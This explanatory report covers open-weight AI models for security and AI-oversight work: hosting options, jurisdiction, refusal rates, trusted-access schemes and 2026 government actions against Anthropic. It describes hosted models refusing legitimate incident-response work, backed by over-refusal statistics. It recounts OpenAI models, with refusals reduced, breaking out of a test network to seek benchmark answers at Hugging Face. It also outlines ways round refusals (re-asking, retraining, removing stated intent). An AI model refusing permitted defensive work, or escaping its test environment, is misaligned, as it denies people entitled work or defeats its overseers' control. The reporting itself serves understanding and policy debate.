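# Open-weight AI models for sensitive security and oversight work: benefits, risks and rules

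## What is an open-weight model, and what does running one yourself change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own computers. The developers of the best-known chatbots keep the weights, and users send their questions to the developers' servers. The difference hardly matters for everyday questions, but it matters a good deal to a security team reading the logs of a break-in or an auditor examining another company's unreleased AI system, because using one of those chatbots would mean sending confidential material to an outsider.

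Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a compatibility guide from August, covers five flagship families: GLM (made by Z.ai), Kimi (Moonshot AI), Qwen (Alibaba), MiniMax and DeepSeek (both named after their makers). In the United States, OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Meta (Llama) publish weights. Europe's main maker is the French company Mistral. The American firms mostly keep their best models closed, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Meta and Mistral each publish some models and keep others closed. The most capable model an American or European agency can download will therefore often be Chinese.

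### From weights to answers

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts: the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the parameters (the numbers used in the calculation, including the weights), and the inference code that runs the model. The weights are by far the largest part. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them at each step, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Storing all the parameters at two bytes each takes about 1.5 terabytes.

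A program called a model server turns this mass of numbers into answers. It loads the weights into memory and opens a network address where other programs can send it text. When a request arrives, the server cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The server converts those scores into probabilities with a standard formula:

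p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, the server picks the most likely token almost every time, while a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The server picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. If the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search of a log file, another program recognises the request and carries it out.

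Nothing in this loop requires contact with the developer. A server with no internet connection draws its answers from the same probabilities as one in the developer's data centre, provided both have the same weights and settings.

Downloadable weights do not make a model open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models do not meet this definition because their developers keep the data or the training methods private. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) gives Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek as examples. This matters to security users, who can alter the model freely but cannot look up what data it was trained on. Licences also vary. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the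 permissive MIT licence, according to the American cloud company CoreWeave, while Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. That licence also applies to compressed copies made by others, such as VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*.

Users can reach a hosted model, by contrast, only through a provider's servers and under the provider's terms. Developers of hosted models have two kinds of safeguard against misuse. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, such as refusing to write ransomware, and only these come with a download. System-level safeguards are those the host applies around the model, namely filters that block suspicious questions or answers, monitoring of what customers do, and bans on accounts.

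Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's trained refusals but none of the provider's other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) does not count filters on harmful output as a safeguard specific to open-weight models, because users can disable them so easily. Trained refusals are only a little harder to get around. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but that testers could get round this by asking again a few times. Users can often remove the refusals altogether by training the model further, and the Centre for Future Generations reports thousands of models altered this way on Hugging Face, a public model library. This helps attackers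 as well as defenders who have good reason to study attack code.

### Three ways to use the same Chinese model

A company that has chosen a Chinese open-weight model still has to decide where to run it. That decision changes the company's legal and practical position more than the choice between, say, GLM and Qwen.

An organization can buy access to a model from its developer. Z.ai, for example, sells its service through a Singapore company. In its *Privacy Policy*, Z.ai commits to generally processing business customers' data in Singapore, not storing the text they send, and telling them about binding law-enforcement demands unless the law forbids it. In its *Terms of Use*, it bars military use, bars customers in the United States from submitting data subject to US export controls, and reserves the right to change or suspend the service at any time. Singapore law governs disputes.

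DeepSeek's terms tie users more closely to China. Under its *Privacy Policy*, the company collects, processes and stores personal data, including what users type, in China. European users' data go straight to the Chinese firm, with no local company in between, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. The *Terms of Use* let the company review users' behaviour by technical means. Under the *Open Platform Terms of Service*, which cover business access, DeepSeek can restrict an account without notice, and disputes go to a Chinese court under mainland Chinese law.

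When a third-party cloud company in the user's own country runs the model, prompts and answers no longer pass through the developer. The French cloud company Scaleway began serving GLM-5.2 ten days after Z.ai announced it (Scaleway, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers several Chinese models through Bedrock, its service for renting models. AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs the models in accounts their developers cannot access and does not share customer data with those developers.

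When a customer runs an open-weight model through a cloud service, the cloud company can still check for misuse and cut off access, as the developer could with a closed model. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes AWS's automated checks for misuse and its right to suspend customers who break its rules or ignore its questions. AWS is stricter with American closed models. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exception for some enterprise customers, and keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for the same period. OpenAI's open-weight models are exempt, and the page lists no Chinese models as subject to this retention. The model maker's licence also applies in the cloud. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers who use Qwen accept Alibaba's licence terms as well as AWS's own.

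Cloud hosts can also change how a model behaves, sometimes unintentionally. Many save memory through quantisation, storing each weight with fewer digits. They also choose the temperature and write the software that recognises tool requests. The software developer Simon Willison considers tool use especially fragile, because a host that gets the expected format slightly wrong can make a good model perform badly. Moonshot AI had enough trouble with other companies' versions of Kimi that it published a testing kit for customers, introduced in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

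A dishonest host could go further and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test available to customers reliably catches a host determined to cheat. Special hardware that certifies which weights are running offers a stronger guarantee, if the host agrees to install it. A later method, described in *API-TAIL* (2026), partly overcomes this problem by comparing a host's replies with replies that the auditor generates from a local copy of the model. When a host swapped a tenth of its replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. The comparison requires the weights, so customers can use it to check a hosted copy of GLM but not Claude.

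The remaining option is self-hosting, which means running the downloaded model on machines the user controls. Neither the developer nor a cloud company is then involved in running the model, and the developer's only remaining influence is through the licence and what it trained into the weights. The licence is worth reading before a project is approved. For example, ConductAtlas' *Governing Law (People's Republic of China)* flags a DeepSeek model licence under which Chinese law governs disputes wherever the user is.

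| | Developer's own service | Third-party cloud at home | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | The developer, and authorities with power over it | The cloud company's systems, and in some cases its staff; the developer does not | The user |
| Who can refuse a request? | The developer, by filter or account ban; the model itself | The cloud company; the model itself | Only the model itself, and the user can retrain it |
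| Who can change the model? | The developer, at any time | The cloud company, through compression, settings or withdrawal | The user |
| Which law applies? | The law in the developer's terms: Singapore for Z.ai, mainland China for DeepSeek | The law governing the cloud company and its contract, plus the model's licence | The user's own law, plus the model's licence |

### Sovereign use, and what it costs

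Vendors use the word "sovereign" loosely. Scaleway presents itself as a sovereign cloud, but a hospital that rents GLM-5.2 from it still sends its data to another company, which can close the account. In the strict sense, sovereign use means that the data stay inside the organisation, no outsider can refuse the task or cut off access, the version stays fixed until the user replaces it, and the user can inspect and retrain the model.

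The developer's own service has none of the four. A domestic cloud service keeps the data away from the developer but not from the cloud company. Renting bare servers and installing the model oneself comes closer because the user controls the weights and settings, but the servers' owner can still switch them off. Only self-hosting on equipment the user controls can provide all four.

The user can read every weight and record every intermediate step of the calculation, but the numbers are unlabelled, and nobody can yet read a model's intentions from them the way a programmer reads source code. AISI counts a base that providers cannot change or retire among the real benefits of open weights. A fixed version helps an investigator who must reproduce the same analysis a year later, but it also keeps its flaws.

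An organisation that hosts its own model also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. If a customer's account is stolen, the provider of a hosted model may notice the strange traffic and block it, whereas a self-hoster has to keep and check its own logs. When a provider discovers a trick that makes its model misbehave, it can quickly fix the service for every customer. A self-hoster has to hear about the problem, find or train a fix, test it and install it, and has to do the same for the server software. The Centre for Future Generations argues that leading providers' advantage increasingly comes from this surrounding work (infrastructure, safety tools, legal compliance), and that open-weight models include none of it by default. Building it takes engineers whom European organisations in particular struggle to keep.

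Self-hosting means giving up a vendor's liability, but vendors accept only limited liability anyway. In the terms that AWS publishes for Claude, Anthropic agrees to defend paying customers against intellectual-property claims, and a self-hoster loses that kind of protection. For most other harm, Anthropic caps its liability at twelve months' fees. Z.ai caps its own at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, so customers of either company could not expect to recover the cost of a serious breach.

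### The work that defenders want done

Five kinds of task come up often in discussions of AI for defence, and all of them involve material an organisation would rather keep private.

Sorting alerts is the most routine of these tasks. Security software in a large organisation raises a constant stream of warnings, most of them false. A model can read each one alongside its context and pass the worrying ones to a person. This requires access to records of who logged in from where, which machines talk to each other, and sometimes the contents of employees' email. Together, this information would give an attacker a fairly good picture of how to break in.

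After a security breach, investigators have to work out how the intruder got in, which accounts were compromised and what data was taken, using logs that may contain many thousands of entries. Hugging Face used a self-hosted model for this in July 2026, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Such logs often contain the intruder's attack code, as well as passwords and access keys, some of which still work.

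Malware analysis means taking apart a hostile program to learn what it does and whom it contacts. A model helps by explaining the machine code in ordinary language. Attackers sometimes build a program for a single victim, so the file alone can reveal who was hit. If news of the file gets out, the attacker learns that the victim has found it.

A model used to find and fix software flaws reads source code, points to a likely mistake, writes a test that triggers it and proposes a repair. The source code may be a trade secret. The list of flaws is even more sensitive, because attackers could use it to break into any system that doesn't yet have the repair.

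The last task is checking other AI systems. A model can read the records of an AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it run commands or send messages) and flag behaviour for human review. It can also give a new model test questions before release and grade the replies. The inputs may include customers' conversations, the outputs of an unreleased product, or the test questions, which lose much of their value once the tested model's developer has seen them. An auditor who sends this material to a hosted model may be sending it to the company under audit or to one of its competitors.

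## Why do hosted models refuse security work?

Even if a security team is willing to send its logs to an outside company, that company's model may refuse to read them. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026 while it was investigating a break-in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that people publish on its site. The company says the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in this processing. One let a dataset supply its own loading code, and the other let commands hidden in a configuration file run on the server. After taking over one machine, the intruder collected keys to the company's cloud systems and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

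The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system exposed the intrusion by connecting several warnings. Investigators then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. The team used AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

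The team first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because analysing the log meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The first disclosure, on 16 July, did not name the models. The Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a longer technical report on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours, though it says such work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

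Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business depends on open models. Its "hours instead of days" claim compares AI with ordinary investigation, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was faster than an unblocked Claude would have been. The refusals are easy to believe because Anthropic describes its own filters in much the same way.

Five days after the first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym, and the models inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. To measure their maximum ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters. The models broke out of the test network through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later attributed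 the attack mainly to an internal research prototype.

OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's (2026) timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

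The developer of the attacking models had switched off their safeguards, leaving them with fewer than the defenders' models had. Hugging Face had wrongly suspected either a hosted model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model without restrictions.

People drew different lessons from the episode. Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before they need one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an attack a defender can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get the account flagged. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

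### Why a filter cannot tell an investigator from an attacker

Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to write a better version, and the question is the same either way. An investigator, unlike an attacker, has permission to work on the affected system, but the evidence of that is in contracts and job descriptions that the model never receives, and anyone can claim to be an incident responder.

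A refusal can come from the model's training or from the host's filters. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes it more likely to begin its reply with a refusal when a new request resembles those examples. Rewording a request can therefore change whether the model refuses.

The host's filter may be a classifier, a separate program that checks the text going into or out of the model. In simplified form, the classifier computes a score s(x) for a text x, and the host blocks the exchange when

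s(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the host chooses. The score depends only on the text, so an investigator and an attacker who paste in the same exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) get the same result. Raising the threshold lets more investigators through, and more attackers with them. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes on texts that differ, but no threshold can separate texts that are identical. For that, the host needs to know something about the person sending them.

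A host can relax its classifier for one trusted customer without changing the model, but to change the trained refusals it has to serve a different version of the model. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face blames "guardrails", a word that covers both classifiers and trained refusals.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that safeguards should ignore a request's stated purpose and judge what it would accomplish. The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, copying secret credentials and deleting the records that would reveal the theft. All three refused one request and carried out the other, purely because the introductions differed, so an attacker can avoid a refusal by leaving out an incriminating introduction.

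Their alternative rates each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Explaining the log of a past attack would probably score low on the first and high on the fourth, so a filter built this way might well have let Hugging Face's work through. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker can get around it by splitting an operation into small requests that each look harmless. This happened in a 2025 attack known as GTG-1002. To catch this, the host must monitor an account over time.

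### How often models refuse legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of these refusals. The team, at the AI data company Scale AI, collected 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which students defend live computer networks against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, all released in 2024. They refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that avoided the useful details as refusals. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

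Refusal rates varied widely by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off its weak points), 34.3% of requests about malware and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused no log analysis requests, although that was the task refused at Hugging Face. The students' logs probably contained much less working attack code than Hugging Face's.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. They also refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often than those that didn't, at 21.8% against 11.6%. They refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them so often.

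It's also possible that people mention their authorisation mainly when they're asking for something sensitive. To check, the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself causes some refusals, although part of the drop could come from asking a second time.

The models did not seem to rely on a list of forbidden words. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the attack words and the claims of permission scored 0.57. A defender therefore can't count on avoiding a refusal by replacing a few suspicious words.

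These exact percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which have different training and filters. The explanation is less dated, because defenders still have to describe attacks to stop them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the American government, ran a more recent test for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. Testers gave models ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, a model receives a version of V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) with a known flaw and its fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each attempt could run for up to 300 turns. The testers counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

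Based on this result, GLM-5.2 is unlikely to stop halfway through a defender's technical job. The result can't be used to compare the refusals trained into different models, because CAISI ran the American models with their public filters on, while GLM-5.2 had no host to add filters. Building exploits is also much closer to attacking than reading logs is.

GLM-5.2 is trained to refuse some requests. CAISI also sent it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published tricks for getting past refusals. But it helped with exploits when nobody stated a malicious purpose. Linder and colleagues found the same weakness in closed models.

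Judging by the CAISI results, Sacks's argument is stronger for log analysis than for exploit development. If an attacker can already download a model that reads logs and explains malware, a hosted model that refuses the same work does little to stop that attacker and deprives defenders of a useful tool. The case for filters is stronger when the hosted model can do things the downloadable one can't. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models, so dropping the filters on those models would give attackers new capabilities. Filters may also stop less skilled attackers who couldn't run a large model themselves.

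### The providers' answer: trusted access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's general-purpose models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work", because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help someone exploit it. In June, Anthropic called making safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Providers also had a political reason for caution. That month, the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards, as Forlini reported.

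Anthropic and OpenAI both try to solve the problem by checking who the customer is, which the host can't tell from the text alone. Security workers who prove their identity through a trusted-access programme get looser filters on their accounts.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By mid-2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed two levels above the ordinary service. One gave approved users of GPT-5.5 more precise safeguards for defensive work such as malware analysis. The other offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised jobs such as penetration testing, in which a client pays testers to break into its systems. Individuals and organisations can apply, but OpenAI does not approve them automatically, and buying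 a contract does not guarantee access to the specialised model. Approved users still have some requests refused.

Anthropic's scheme was simpler at the time of the Hugging Face attack. In July, it was a free programme with a single level of access, which covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access for vetted defenders and $35 million in credits for open-source security. The full expansion followed on 6 October, with three levels of access and the more powerful Mythos models.

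| Anthropic's level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking software flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

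As of December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires first-level applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. From 15 December, that protection must include login methods that resist phishing. Red Team applicants also need background checks on their staff and evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

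Some requests stay off limits at every level, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass data destruction and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns approved users that its filters may block permitted work by mistake.

Some defenders will have more trouble qualifying than others. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. A defence contractor may therefore face more questions than a bank that wants help with the same malware.

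Two days after the expansion, Anthropic (2026) launched another programme offering models, threat research and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. This provides much more than a looser filter, and could help a small water company more than another level of access would.

### Would trusted access have helped during the attack?

Hugging Face could probably have avoided many of the refusals by enrolling in the two companies' programmes beforehand. Both programmes now explicitly cover malware analysis, and Anthropic's also covers incident response. Neither company's programme page gives a refusal rate for approved users, so the number of refusals it could have avoided is a guess.

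Applying during the attack would have been much less useful. The intrusion ended on Monday 13 July. Under the seven-business-day target that Anthropic set in October, an application sent that day could have waited until 22 July. Under the two-day target in force by December, the answer would have come by 15 July, but Hugging Face did the analysis in hours. On some types of account, an administrator must also switch on the new access after approval, when the security team may be busy replacing everyone's passwords.

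OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme in July, but only after discovering that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and begun reconstructing it with open models. Other victims can't expect a provider to have such a direct stake in their case.

Outside investigators called in after a break-in may also face a delay. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its relaxed access for a client, and aims to process requests in about a week. A firm that already has this approval can start at once, so a company that relies on outside help should ask about it when signing the contract.

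Enrolling early takes little effort and is worth doing even for an organisation that plans to host its own model. Preparing a self-hosted model in advance, as Hugging Face advises, takes more work because someone has to find the hardware and test the model on realistic logs. The two preparations also protect against different things. Anthropic's programme normally requires customers to let the company retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

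## Can a provider or a government cut off a hosted model?

Trusted access lets more of a defender's requests through the filters, but the provider can still close the account, and a government can order the provider to switch the model off. Anthropic's customers saw both kinds of risk in 2026. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline for 18 days in June, and the Pentagon spent most of the year trying to remove Claude from defence work because Anthropic would not drop two restrictions from its terms.

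### What the providers' terms allow

The American providers OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit malicious hacking and weapons development. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also required the company's approval for national-security or intelligence work. An incident team studying malware from its own network is within these rules, even if a filter blocks the request. An intelligence analyst is at greater risk of breaking them, because a legal task can still violate the contract.

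Large customers can negotiate looser rules. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that covered Pentagon use of Claude in January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

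Providers also restrict who can be a customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China or Russia. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve. A European manufacturer's incident team could therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought the parent company.

The 30-day retention for Fable applies outside AWS too, and Anthropic uses the stored data to study jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). In 2025, OpenAI also kept business customers' data for up to 30 days by default, with shorter retention for customers it approved. Staff may read exchanges that automated checks have flagged, and security work is often flagged. An incident team should cancel any stolen passwords in a log before uploading it. An auditor who has promised a client confidentiality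 may break that promise by pasting in the client's files.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. This covers some forms of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A security team that wants to train its own copy of GLM on a year of Claude's best incident reports would need to check with Anthropic first, because the result might count as a competing model. An auditor who wants to train a grading model on a provider's answers would need to check with that provider for the same reason.

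Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend customers it reasonably believes are breaking its rules, and stop the service when the law forbids it to continue. Either could cut off an incident team in the middle of an investigation, and a legal ban could do so even if the team had done nothing wrong.

Providers can also retire a model. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Sixty days is enough for an incident team, but not for an auditor who has to repeat a test a year later. The safeguards around a model can change much faster, as Fable's did in June.

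### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the government about this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

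The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

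Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It also asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. An American hospital using Fable through an American cloud company lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's other models kept working.

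The government published neither the order nor its reasons. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds given in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company it needs an export licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

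Commerce regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this letter was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown also doubts that renting out a model counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as the customer received no code or technology. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and notice steps the law requires. The government's best argument rests on the models' reported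 hacking abilities, which Mayer Brown accepts give some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but thought the case for doing so here was far too weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the discovered flaws as minor and already known. After further testing, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit.

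Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took a tool away from American defenders while foreign attackers could get the same help from a Chinese company. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US over the shutdown. The American company had built its product on Fable and lost access to it within a day of the order, despite its contract with Anthropic. It argued that it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and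 Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, less than two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Customers had no part in the negotiations before Fable's return,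 and the model they got back behaved differently.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The two usage limits were already in force when the Pentagon signed the agreement and when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance.

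In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without those bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

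Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human involvement, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

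Hegseth replied that a company should have no veto over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, added in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that the model might contain hidden backdoors, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that the last claim referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

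On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The Pentagon got six months to phase it out.

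Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the law. Her final order permanently blocks the measures, but the Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

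She found that once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the copy or shut it down. A deployed copy also can't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before installing. The two usage limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. So Michael was wrong that the company could switch off Claude in the middle of a battle, at least for these copies. By the end of the case the government had stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

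The second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, took that kind of worry more seriously and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, "The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the supply-chain risk label "a spectacular overreach" and seen no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

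Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and in practice the Pentagon can keep removing Claude. The effect on contractors is narrower than Hegseth announced. After an earlier April ruling left the same label in force, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. A security firm with both military and civilian clients might therefore need two sets of tools.

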